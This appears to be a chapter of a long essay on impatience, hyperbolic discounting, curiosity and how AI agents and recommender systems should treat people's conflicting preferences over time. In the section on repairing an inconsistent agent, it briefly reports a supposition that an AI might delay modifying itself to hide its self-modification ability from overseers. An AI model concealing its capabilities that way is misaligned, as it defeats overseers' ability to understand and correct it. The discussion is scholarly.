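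None of this refutes Schmidhuber, because he rewards improvement in a model rather than its level of confidence or agreement. A model that makes itself certain of everything resembles the agent in the dark room, the case his formula was designed to avoid. Rewarding increases in confidence would not help, since the increases add up to the final level minus the starting one. The more important difference is that compression progress depends on observations. An agent that is confidently wrong about what it sees needs more bits to encode it, so its observations can correct its mistakes. A model that scores its own answers has no such check. The check weakens once the agent can choose or manufacture its observations, as Yudkowsky's devices would allow.

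### Would a language model choose what people choose?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues tested a related assumption. They gave the potion game to five models, 50 times each, and compared the models' choices with those of the 175 students.

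On average the students made the right potion in 40 per cent of their free turns and 64 per cent of turns in the surprise test. They did better in the test because most of them had moved from one potion to the next and learned several recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than the students in the free turns but much worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did badly in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the students. Like them, it moved from one potion to the next, and it learned nearly every recipe.

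On all the measures combined, every model was further from the nearest student than the students were from each other. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as a student in the experiment, made little difference. The result also held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen game as the students. All these models now have successors, and Gemini's results suggest that the gap may narrow.

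Eight of the students also repeated one success in much the same way, so this behavior is not in itself inhuman. The problem is that nearly all the runs of a given model behaved alike, while the students varied widely. Choosing a goal is also a different task from judging one. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to judge whether a task would interest people, and a model could do that well even if it would spend its own turns making the same potion. The experiment gives more reason for concern about letting a model set an agent's goals directly, or about running many copies of one model and expecting their interests to vary as much as a group of people's.

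## Is human impatience a preference, an error or an artefact?

Looks's claim about pacing assumes that people discount hyperbolically. He took this from Ainslie, who found the pattern in pigeons before looking for it in people. Researchers have since measured impatience in tens of thousands of people, but disagree about what the measurements mean.

### Reversals in pigeons and people

In a 1974 experiment, Ainslie gave ten pigeons a key that delivered a little food as soon as they pecked it. If they left it alone for a few seconds, they got more. Most of the birds pecked it on over 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking this one prevented the first key from appearing. Three of the birds consistently pecked the earlier key, but not when pecking it did not prevent the first key from appearing. They therefore seem to have preferred the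 larger reward while both rewards were still some way off.

The psychologist James Mazur measured the curve in 1987. His pigeons chose between a small amount of grain $A_1$ after a fixed delay $D_1$ and a larger amount $A_2$ after a delay $D_2$. He lengthened $D_2$ when a bird favoured the larger amount and shortened it when the bird favoured the smaller one, until the bird was indifferent. If a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ is worth $A/(1+kD)$, the bird is indifferent when

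$$D_2 = \frac{A_2}{A_1}\,D_1 + \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{A_2}{A_1} - 1\right)$$

If the longer wait brings three times as much grain, hyperbolic discounting predicts that each second added to the short wait will lengthen the matching long wait by three seconds. Exponential discounting predicts an increase of exactly one second, because under it only the gap between the two delays matters. Mazur found increases of more than one second, which fits hyperbolic discounting and rules out exponential discounting.

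In an early study of human impatience, published in 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. Typical answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years, equivalent to annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. Mazur's formula fits these answers only if $k$ falls from 0.33 a month to 0.25 and then 0.16, so impatience declined with delay even faster than a hyperbola with constant $k$ predicts.

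In 1983, Ainslie and a colleague reported that many people said they would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would wait for the $100 if both payments were three months later. Those who still preferred the $50 at three months switched to the $100 when the $50 was a year away. A beta-delta agent would not make that last switch, because neither comparison includes an immediate payment.

Ainslie's pigeons experienced the delays, while the people only answered questions about them. In Halevy's terms, the people's answers show that their preferences are not stationary, but someone can give such answers and still keep to every plan they make.

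### How strong is present bias?

Most modern studies report the beta-delta model's $\beta$, which is 1 for someone who gives the present no special weight. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang pooled 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They found signs that researchers were more likely to report strong effects, and correcting for this raised the overall figure to 0.87.

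Estimates of $\beta$ also depend on how participants are asked to choose. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, cite a review of experiments in which participants divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one payment or the other. These experiments often find a $\beta$ of about 1.

Even a $\beta$ of 0.66 implies weaker present bias than the examples above. In the puzzle book example, where peeking brings 10 at once and solving brings 18 one step later, a beta-delta reader peeks only if $\beta$ is below 10/18, or 0.56. At 0.66, the delayed 18 is worth 11.9, so the reader solves the puzzle. If solving brought only 14, it would be worth 9.2 and the reader would peek. We would therefore expect an average person to give in when the two rewards are close and resist when they are far apart.

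In the widest survey, *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) questioned 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants imagined choosing between about a tenth of a typical month's household income now and 10 per cent more in a year, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. If they took the money now, the later offer rose to $600 and then $750. The researchers combined all the answers into a score from 0, for always waiting, to 19, for never waiting. Country averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, with a mean of 10.3. Scores varied far more within countries than between them.

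Ruggeri and colleagues also looked for specific anomalies, including present bias. They counted people as present-biased if they would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but would wait for the $550 if both payments were a year later. The most common of the four main anomalies was discounting gains more than losses, which 40 per cent of participants did. Fewer than 40 per cent therefore showed present bias, although some people in every country did.

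Inflation raised impatience and lowered present bias. When prices rise by 50 per cent a year, $750 in a year buys what $500 buys today, so even the best offer in the survey is no reason to wait. People in that position take the earlier payment whatever the dates are, which makes them look extremely impatient even though their choices are consistent and sensible.

Researchers asked all of these questions in one sitting, but to see whether people abandon their plans, they have to ask the same person at two different times. Halevy did so in 2015 and found that at least half of his participants were time-consistent, though only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent participants also had stationary preferences, so ordinary present bias can't explain their reversals, which may have come from a change in their circumstances.

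Experiments show present bias more clearly with work than with money, perhaps because people can't save or borrow effort. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked participants to divide tedious tasks between two dates, then to choose again when the first date arrived. In their 2015 paper, they estimated $\beta$ at about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money.

Experiments like this may underestimate present bias because researchers usually carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, to save money and encourage honest choices. A choice about work "now" therefore probably has no effect. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was greater in the one decision whose consequences were certain as well as immediate.

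### Three explanations for one curve

The obvious explanation for human impatience is that people have a real preference for the present. They want a thing more when they can have it now, and tomorrow they will again prefer what they can have that day.

The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a perfectly reasonable agent could produce the same curve. Suppose a promised reward might disappear, with a constant risk $\lambda$ per unit of time. If the agent knows $\lambda$, it should discount exponentially, by $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. If it does not know $\lambda$ and thinks small risks more likely than large ones, it has to average over the possibilities:

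$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda\tau}\,\frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+k\tau}$$

This is Mazur's hyperbola. The curve flattens because a promise that has survived for a long time is probably a safe one.

Sozou's curve need not lead to broken plans, however. Take the earlier agent with $k=1$, which planned on Monday to turn down 16 on Tuesday and wait for 30 on Wednesday. If the offer is still good on Tuesday, the agent has reason to think the offer is safer than it seemed on Monday. The chance of the offer lasting one more day is now $\tfrac{1}{3} \div \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the 30 is worth 20 and the agent waits as planned. It would take the 16 only if Tuesday's offer were a new promise from someone it knew nothing about, because the 30 would then be worth 15.

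The remaining explanation is that people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them, and err in a particular way. Suppose someone would like to discount by 4 per cent a month, which is an annual rate of 39 per cent whatever the delay. They can't do the sum reliably, so they move their estimate of the payment's present value a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent of its face value, which looks like a safe guess.

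| Delay | Correct value of $100 | Value they state | Implied annual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96 | $87 | 82% |
| 1 year | $61 | $59 | 41% |
| 7 years | $3 | $13 | 26% |

The person looks very impatient over a month and remarkably patient over seven years, yet has no special feeling about the present at all.

A related idea is that people perceive time itself in a distorted way. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect*, note that models of discounting improve when they assume that subjective time follows the Weber–Fechner law, in which perceived length grows with the logarithm of real length. If a delay $\tau$ feels like $\ln(1+k\tau)$, someone who discounts exponentially in felt time weights a reward after that delay by $e^{-\ln(1+k\tau)}$, which is again $1/(1+k\tau)$.

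Since so many mechanisms produce the same curve, measuring it more precisely won't settle the matter. The explanations differ in what they predict elsewhere.

| | Preference for the present | Uncertain delivery | Difficult sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move both payments later by the same amount | More patient | More patient | No change |
| Ask again when the earlier payment is due | Switches to it | Keeps to the plan | Random changes |
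| Remove the delay but keep the arithmetic | Curve disappears | Curve disappears | Curve remains |
| Offer to remove the earlier option | Accepts, if sophisticated | Prefers to keep it | No particular view |

### Discounting without delay

Enke and colleagues tested the third row. They asked 500 people to value payments such as "$50 in 12 months" and, separately, "$50 shrunk 12 times", each time by 4 per cent. The shrunken payment was available immediately and worth exactly $50 \times 0.96^{12}$, or $30.64, so neither impatience nor distrust could justify any other answer. A wrong answer could cost the participant real money.

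People showed the hyperbolic pattern even in the tasks without delays. Implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, 86 per cent as much, for every twelve extra rounds of shrinking in the tasks without delays. Individuals tended to make similar valuations in both kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.34.

Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other people how sure they were of their valuations, and gave them some of the questions twice. In the choices that people were sure of and repeated exactly, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as much as in the other choices. For another group, the researchers made the questions harder, for instance by writing $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" and allowing 25 seconds. People were less sure of these answers, which were also more hyperbolic.

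Doubt also seems to make people more open to correction. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that their impatience was not simply what they wanted.

These results cast doubt on many estimates of $\beta$. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the tasks without delays, they got a $\beta$ of 0.85, close to the average of 0.82 that Cheung and colleagues found for money. An estimate that relies on the shape of the curve may therefore mostly measure poor arithmetic.

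The first row of the table, by contrast, looks like evidence of real present bias, though a much smaller bias than the curve suggests. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, people became slightly more patient, with implied annual impatience falling by 3 to 4 percentage points, both for hypothetical money and for real food-delivery vouchers. In the tasks without delay, the corresponding change went the other way. The increase in patience was no larger among people who doubted their answers or on harder questions. The gap between the payments stays the same, so difficulty should distort both choices equally.

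Critics have attacked the method of removing the delay, but as Oprea used it in an earlier study of gambles, where he removed the risk instead. He compared a 10 per cent chance of $25 with a certain payment of 10 per cent of $25, and found that people made the same apparent mistakes in valuing both. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, reports a re-analysis with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions, and they accounted for most of the similarity. The others mostly valued the certain payments correctly and still showed the usual attitudes to risk. Oprea replied that his result holds on average even in that smaller group, and that the critics overestimate how confused people were.

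The same worry applies to delays. If participants misunderstood what "shrunk 12 times" meant, we can learn little from their answers about why they discount a payment that is 12 months away. But the evidence from people's confidence and from harder questions doesn't depend on the shrinking task, and it supports the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence about cause, since people who are sure of their answers may also have different tastes.

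Careless answers probably add to the problem. Ruggeri and colleagues began with 25,877 responses and removed 6,141 from people who failed an attention check asking whether they would rather receive some money now or pay the same amount in a year.

### Who wants their hands tied?

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes telling present bias from a response to uncertainty by whether a person wants to limit their future choices. Someone who expects to be tempted should want to remove the temptation, while someone who is unsure about the future should want to keep the option open. Wanting the temptation removed therefore suggests present bias, but not wanting it removed doesn't rule present bias out, because a naive person, who doesn't foresee being tempted, won't ask for this even if their bias is strong.

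In a famous 2002 experiment, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that students would set themselves costly deadlines to avoid procrastinating. Wertenbroch now accepts evidence that someone tampered with the data, says that much or all of it is false, and has asked the journal to retract the paper. He had no access to the data himself. The effect still seems to be real, since a replication that Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin published in July 2026 found demand for costly deadlines. Wertenbroch also cites other studies, including ones on saving, smoking and online games, as evidence that people will restrict their own choices.

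Some of this demand for commitment may come from confusion, as Enke and colleagues note in discussing earlier work. A participant who doesn't understand the offer may accept it at random, and an experimenter would count that as self-knowledge.

Another test compares choices for oneself with choices for others. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) describes a longitudinal experiment in which people showed present bias when an allocation affected only themselves, but not when they decided for someone else. If the bias came from difficult arithmetic or doubts about payment, it should have appeared in both kinds of decision. Temptation explains the difference better, because another person's reward does not tempt the chooser. But people might also think more carefully when they are responsible for someone else.

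Most of the hyperbolic curve for money is probably error, though there is also a small real bias towards the present. The bias is larger for effort, where people do change their minds when the time comes. Uncertain delivery explains a good deal of the impatience in places with high inflation, but on Sozou's account it is no reason to abandon a plan that is going well. Looks relies on preference reversals, and the evidence supports them, though in a milder form than a hyperbola with $k=1$ implies.

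### Impatience for answers

Looks's argument is about learning and enjoyment, and someone who is patient with money might still be impatient for an answer. Molnar and Golman (2024), in *Impatience for information*, tested this in two experiments with 2,406 people. Delaying the information made people significantly less willing to work or pay for it, even when it would be just as useful later. The immediacy effect was stronger for information than for money and did not depend on how people expected to feel once they knew the answer.

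This is the best direct support for Looks, but Molnar and Golman explain it differently. They think curiosity is a drive that soon passes, so someone who declines an answer that would come tomorrow may correctly expect not to care by then. A hyperbolic discounter also puts a low value today on tomorrow's answer, but still wants it fully when tomorrow comes.

In *Urges now, interests later*, Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues (2025) divide curiosity into a fairly stable interest and an urge that rises and fades quickly. They found a present bias towards questions that provoke an urge in a study of 702 people. Suppose a piece of gossip has an interest of 2 and an urge of 6, while a question about history has 5 and 1.

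| | Gossip | History |
|---|---|---|
| Answer available now | **8** | 6 |
| Answer next week, when the urge has gone | 2 | **5** |

The person plans to read history next week but, when next week brings fresh gossip, reads that instead. The example has no discount function. The plan reverses because one part of curiosity fades faster than the other, much as the earlier agent's plan reversed because it discounted learning and company at different rates. An observer who fitted a hyperbolic discount function to these choices would describe the behaviour roughly correctly but misidentify its cause.

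People sometimes wish in advance that they would not be tempted to find something out. *Information and Temptation* (2023) argues for treating information that people would rather not have like other temptation goods, and suggests that it might sometimes be better if nobody produced such information. A reader who asks a friend not to reveal a story's ending is making a similar judgment.

Other evidence links curiosity to patience. In *Curiosity evolves as information unfolds*, Hsiung, Poh and colleagues (2023) studied people watching animated drawings that slowly became recognisable. Hsiung told Medical Xpress (2023) that when people were more curious, "they were actually more willing to wait". Scientific American's *No Spoilers, Please! Why Curiosity Makes Us Patient* contrasts this with the usual view of curiosity as an itch, and gives the example of people watching a murder mystery.

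The two sets of results are compatible if the wait itself is rewarding. In Molnar and Golman's experiments, the wait had no reward of its own. Someone watching a drawing take shape keeps seeing something new, and gives up the rest by demanding the answer. Suppose each of eight seconds of watching brings a reward of 2, and the answer brings 10 at once. Watching brings 16 in total without discounting. A hyperbolic viewer with $k=0.1$ per second values it at 12.2 and keeps watching, while one with $k=1$ values it at 5.4 and asks for the answer.

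This partly supports Looks's view, since curious people chose the slowly unfolding experience. But it also counts against his remark that a hyperbolic discounter can't choose a good order voluntarily, because these viewers could regulate themselves, at least over a short time and with something to look at. They might do worse at the end of a long story. *Impatience Over Time* predicts that impatience grows as a wait nears its end, because people want closure.

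### Too many chocolates too soon

Ainslie's idea of premature satiation requires people to use up pleasures faster than is best for them. *Slow Down! Insensitivity to Rate of Consumption Leads to Avoidable Satiation* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2013) found this in four experiments, two with a favourite snack and two with an enjoyable video game. Participants who set their own pace tired of the snack or game sooner than they needed to, and enjoyed it less than participants to whom the experimenters assigned a slower pace.

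That second finding is very close to what Looks said about art. The experience was better when something outside the person held it back. But Galak and colleagues attribute this finding to a mistaken belief. People don't realise that longer breaks slow satiation, so they see no reason to take them.

Their earlier work supports this reading. In *Is variety the spice of life?* (2011), Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein found that people prefer variety when they consume something continuously, but prefer repeating a single favourite when the breaks are long enough. People foresaw that they would want variety at a fast pace, but underestimated how much a slower pace would change this. Impatience can't explain the error, because choosing between variety and repetition doesn't make any pleasure come sooner.

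The size of the discounting required is another reason for doubt. Suppose a second chocolate is worth 5 now and 9 after a three-minute break. A hyperbolic discounter eats it now only if

$$5 > \frac{9}{1+3k}, \qquad \text{so } k > 0.27 \text{ per minute}$$

With the same $k$, $100 tomorrow would be worth about 26 cents today, and people clearly don't discount money that steeply. Thaler's respondents valued $30 in three months at $15 now. In Mazur's formula, the $k$ implied by that answer would reduce the value of a chocolate three minutes away by less than 0.01%.

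Someone could reply that people discount food and answers much more steeply than money, as pigeons discount grain over seconds, and that a beta-delta agent might lose a fixed share of a reward's value as soon as there is any delay. But in the chocolate example $\beta$ would have to be below 0.56, and the average for rewards other than money was 0.66. Most of those estimates also come from waits of days or weeks, whereas the viewer in Looks decides within seconds which part of a painting to look at next. Researchers have had trouble reliably producing present bias with rewards that people consume on the spot, so we can't safely assume that it is equally strong in the viewer's case.

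The evidence on breaks is also in some doubt. *Anticipatory Savoring and Consumption* notes conflicting findings on how the interval between pieces of food affects how much people eat. In Galak and colleagues' work, people ate more when the gaps between chocolates were longer, which fits slower satiation, but appetite for food also depends on the stomach. The video-game experiments avoid that complication and are closer to the pleasures Looks had in mind.

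If inattention is the main cause, part of Looks's conclusion still holds without his explanation. A novelist who withholds the ending still improves the reader's evening, because the reader would otherwise have gone too fast out of ignorance. Like the naive agent with the puzzle book, readers would have to learn from experience that paced books are better. An artificial agent that discounts exponentially could make the same mistake if it had the wrong model of its own appetite.

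A direct test would have people choose the pace of a game a week before it starts and again when it starts. Players who only overlook satiation should choose the same fast pace both times, and slow down once someone tells them that breaks help. Players who discount hyperbolically should choose a slow pace in advance and a faster one when the game starts, even if they understand their own appetite well.

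## Should the agent share, serve or correct human impatience?

Suppose a player asks a week ahead for a slow game, then asks for a fast one when it starts. An AI agent that sets the pace has to decide which request to follow. This decision is separate from how the agent discounts its own rewards, since a perfectly patient agent could still speed the game up because the player asked.

### How the agent should discount its own rewards

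Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent plans requires an agent's later weights to be a constant multiple of its original ones. It also covers agents whose discounting changes with age, as when people become less short-sighted as they grow older. An agent that becomes more patient can break this condition even if it discounts exponentially at every age. In the earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, suppose the agent's daily discount factor rises from 0.5 on Monday to 0.9 on Tuesday. On Monday the payments are worth 8 and 7.5 to the agent, so it plans to take the 16. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 27, so it waits. This agent also abandons its plan without learning anything new, but here the earlier plan was the impatient one.

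Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change little in total, the agent loses little by changing its plans, as measured by its original weights. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore can't ruin its behaviour.

For larger inconsistencies, they suggest that the agent treat its future selves as opponents in a game. Each time step has its own player, who chooses one action and judges the result by their own weights. The agent looks for a policy that no player would want to depart from if the others kept to it.

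In their example, the first player can take 4 and end the game, or take 1 and let the second player choose. The second player can take 3 immediately, or take 1 and then 3 a step later. The first player weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, and the second player weights the last two steps 3 and 1.

| Rewards in order | Value to first player | Value to second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3 | 5 | **9** |
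| 1, 1, 3 | **9** | 6 |

The first player prefers the longest sequence but knows the second player would take the 3 at once, so it takes the 4. This is Strotz's consistent planning in a more general setting, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy always exists under their assumptions.

There may be several such policies. The earlier agent, which looked only two steps ahead and waited forever for a growing prize, has two. If it expects its next self to claim the prize, it should wait, because the prize will grow from 1/2 to 2/3. If it expects its next self to wait, it should claim the prize now, because any later reward lies beyond its horizon. The first policy ends with 2/3 and the second with 1/2. Both are better than nothing, but the agent's successive selves need some way to settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounting from the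 start.

### Repairing an inconsistent agent

Miller and Yampolskiy point out that time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational by economists' usual definition. An agent that disagrees with its future self resembles two people with different tastes. Miller and Yampolskiy still expect many such agents to want their preferences changed, because they can't trust their future selves to carry out their plans.

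The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs would generally protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. He allowed exceptions where a change would make other agents behave better. For instance, an AI might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail so that nobody would try it. Miller and Yampolskiy apply this exception to an agent's future selves. An agent that discounts by $1/(1+t)$ could switch to

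$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the time since the switch. As $m$ grows by one each day, $t$ falls by one for any fixed date, so the weight on that date never changes.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 16/2 = 8 | **30/3 = 10** |
| On Tuesday, with no switch | **16** | 30/2 = 15 |
| On Tuesday, after switching on Monday | 16/2 = 8 | **30/3 = 10** |
| On Tuesday, after switching that day | **16** | 30/2 = 15 |

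The repair makes the agent keep whatever preferences it has when it switches. If the agent waits until Tuesday to switch, it keeps the preference it regretted on Monday.

It also makes the agent more patient over time. On the day of the switch, the agent would rather have 16 at once than anything less than 32 the next day. A day later, it will give up an immediate 16 for anything over 24 the next day. That threshold falls to about 17.5 after ten days and about 16.2 after a hundred. The agent's later choices are all ones it wanted on the day of the switch, but a designer who wants a steady degree of patience should use an exponential function instead.

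Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not repair itself. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike the change itself. It might control its future self in some other way, or decide that it needs the time for something more urgent. It might also delay the repair to hide from its overseers that it can modify itself. Measuring time could also cause problems, since $m$ depends on elapsed time, which relativity makes different for agents that move very fast or are near a black hole.

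A naive agent will leave its discount function alone simply because it sees nothing to repair. A safeguard that protects an agent's good goals from tampering will also protect a bad discount function. All this favours choosing the discount function before the agent starts work, when a mistake is easier to correct and the agent doesn't have to rewrite itself.

Some researchers would omit the discount function and let the environment account for the risks of waiting, much as Schmidhuber advises. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but note that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

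None of these arguments is a reason for the agent to share human impatience. To help an impatient person, the agent needs a model of their impatience, which it can have without being impatient itself.

A designer who builds an agent from a language model may not get to choose its discount function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o's choices between money sooner and money later closely followed a hyperbola. The model may have picked this up from human writing, along with the arithmetic errors that account for much of the human curve. GPT-4o is an old model, and answers about imagined payments don't show that a model would break a plan. A better test would have an agent plan a long task and work until a tempting option became available, then check whether it changed course. If it did, telling it to be patient might help, but the designer would have to check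 that the instruction still worked late in the task.

### Which of a person's preferences should it serve?

The simplest policy is to do what the person wants now. The present self is the only one who can object, and may know something the earlier self didn't. Someone who planned on Monday to wait for a reward of 30 might want the reward of 16 on Tuesday because the rent is due. Obedience also lets the user correct the agent, which matters because an agent that overrules its user for the sake of a wiser self could be wrong about what that self wants.

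As an alternative, *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies the law of fiduciaries to AI. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. Loyalty can mean following that person's directions or using one's own judgment to serve their best interests. Benthall and Shekman favour the best-interests model for AI systems because nobody can give a complex system complete instructions. An email provider, for example, may keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. They would still let an AI strictly obey some people, such as the operators of a medical AI that serves its patients' best interests.

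An agent could instead side with the planning self, for whom both payments are still far off. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary AI might learn a person's rewards while assuming one level of patience, then make recommendations with the same rewards but more patience. They compare this to an investment adviser who encourages a client to think about the long term.

Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that this step is risky. An adviser that had only watched Carol and David at the gym could easily give David the advice that suits Carol, so it would have to ask them what they hoped to get from going.

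The planning self can also be wrong. Someone who promises on Sunday to run at six the next morning may have forgotten how cold it is at that hour. And for an agent or person who is becoming more patient, the earlier plan is the impatient one. So a preference doesn't have authority just because it came first. The best argument for favoring the planning self is that temptation influences it less, but that argument fails when the later choice reflects experience.

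A more demanding standard is the person's considered judgment, meaning what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought about them. This works well when impatience comes from a mistake. If someone undervalues a delayed payment because they can't calculate what it's worth, the agent can do the calculation for them, and few people would object. The standard is less helpful for a smoker who knows the risks, wants to stop and also wants a cigarette. More thought might lead him to endorse either desire, and some people decide after reflection that they would rather enjoy today.

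*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people's preferences can change without becoming better informed. They may drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. People also change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art to learn to appreciate it. In such cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

The agent could compromise by adding up what each option is worth to the person on different days. In the hyperbolic example, waiting has a slightly higher total.

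| | Take 16 on Tuesday | Wait for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's value | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday's value | 16 | 15 |
| Monday plus Tuesday | 24 | **25** |
| Monday plus twice Tuesday | 40 | 40 |
| Sunday, Monday and Tuesday | 29.3 | **32.5** |

If Tuesday's preferences count twice, the options tie, and if they count for any more than that, the 16 wins. Adding the preferences of Sunday or any earlier day makes waiting look better, so enough planning selves can always outweigh a single tempted one. Summing the values this way also assumes that a unit of value on Monday equals one on Tuesday, which nothing in the example justifies.

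The game-theoretic policy doesn't solve this problem either. It predicts that the selves here will take the 16 when none can bind another, but it gives no reason to think they should.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also raises the weighting problem, and objects that adding up moments ignores the fact that a single person lives through them. It proposes instead an agent that meets the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which is best. It respects the values behind a person's requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people.

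These requirements describe good human assistants rather well, but they conflict when impatience matters. A novelist who has asked the agent to help her finish a book might later ask it to turn on the television. Respecting her autonomy favours turning it on, but respecting her deeper values favours reminding her about the book. The agent could partly satisfy both requirements by reminding her and then turning on the television. If she wants the agent to be firmer, she can ask for that in advance.

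### Chips, salad and recommendations

This choice already arises in recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts or videos to show people. Most of them learn from what people click and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a system to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

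Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a planning side. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the planning side still wants more. While its interest lasts, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and each takes time worth $W$ elsewhere. Once the planning side has had enough, the user tries to leave, but each item has a probability $p$ of triggering the impulsive side, which goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items viewed, $T$, and their net value to the planning side, $S$, are

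$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the planning side keeps the user away altogether. The table takes $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Lasting interest $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
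| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A visit of 20 items is worth 20 to the user if the content holds their interest, and nothing if it only tempts them to continue. A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only the content's moreishness (how strongly it tempts users to continue), maximizing the length of visits leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit entirely, even though engagement had risen until then.

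The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the harm comes from treating their choices as their preferences. A well-meaning agent that sorted someone's feed by their past clicks would make the same mistake.

But removing all temptation can also be a mistake. Suppose more moreish items are also slightly better, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.4p$. With $q = 0.9$, the user gets a value of 10 when $p = 0$ and 11 when $p = 0.5$, so an agent that sided with the planning self would keep some of the temptation. If the platform keeps raising $p$ to lengthen visits, however, the value falls to zero at about $p = 0.93$.

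Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the planning side. Their model shows what follows from this assumption but can't justify it.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) gave 6,488 people personalized recommendations in real time, based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations that matched their ideals, but felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent.

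This is good evidence that people can tell a system something useful that their clicks don't show. It is weaker evidence about which self is right, because people judge whether their time was well spent with the same reflective judgment that produced their ideals. Counting clicks would likewise have favoured the present self. To avoid both biases, researchers would have to follow people for months and look at outcomes such as sleep, friendships and whether they kept using the system.

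A study of Twitter supports the same conclusion. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) reports that people in the study felt less negative emotion and more satisfaction when political tweets were selected by their stated preferences instead of their engagement. The engagement-based selection also contained more antisocial content. The paper itself proposes a recommender that separates temptation from enrichment, which it defines broadly as whatever users genuinely want to optimize. That definition leaves the designer to choose between stated preferences and long-term benefits when the two conflict.

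Learning from behaviour isn't always harmful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a single list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. But economists normally estimate such gains from people's choices, which assumes that people choose what is good for them. That assumption is more reasonable when people are shopping for a lamp than when they are scrolling late at night.

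Attempts to correct people's behaviour can go wrong if the system keeps learning from that behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from those changes, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows why a more engaging platform could be good or bad for users. Adding a patient adviser to a system that still rewards engagement carries a similar risk, because the system will also learn from how people respond to the advice.

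### The charge of paternalism

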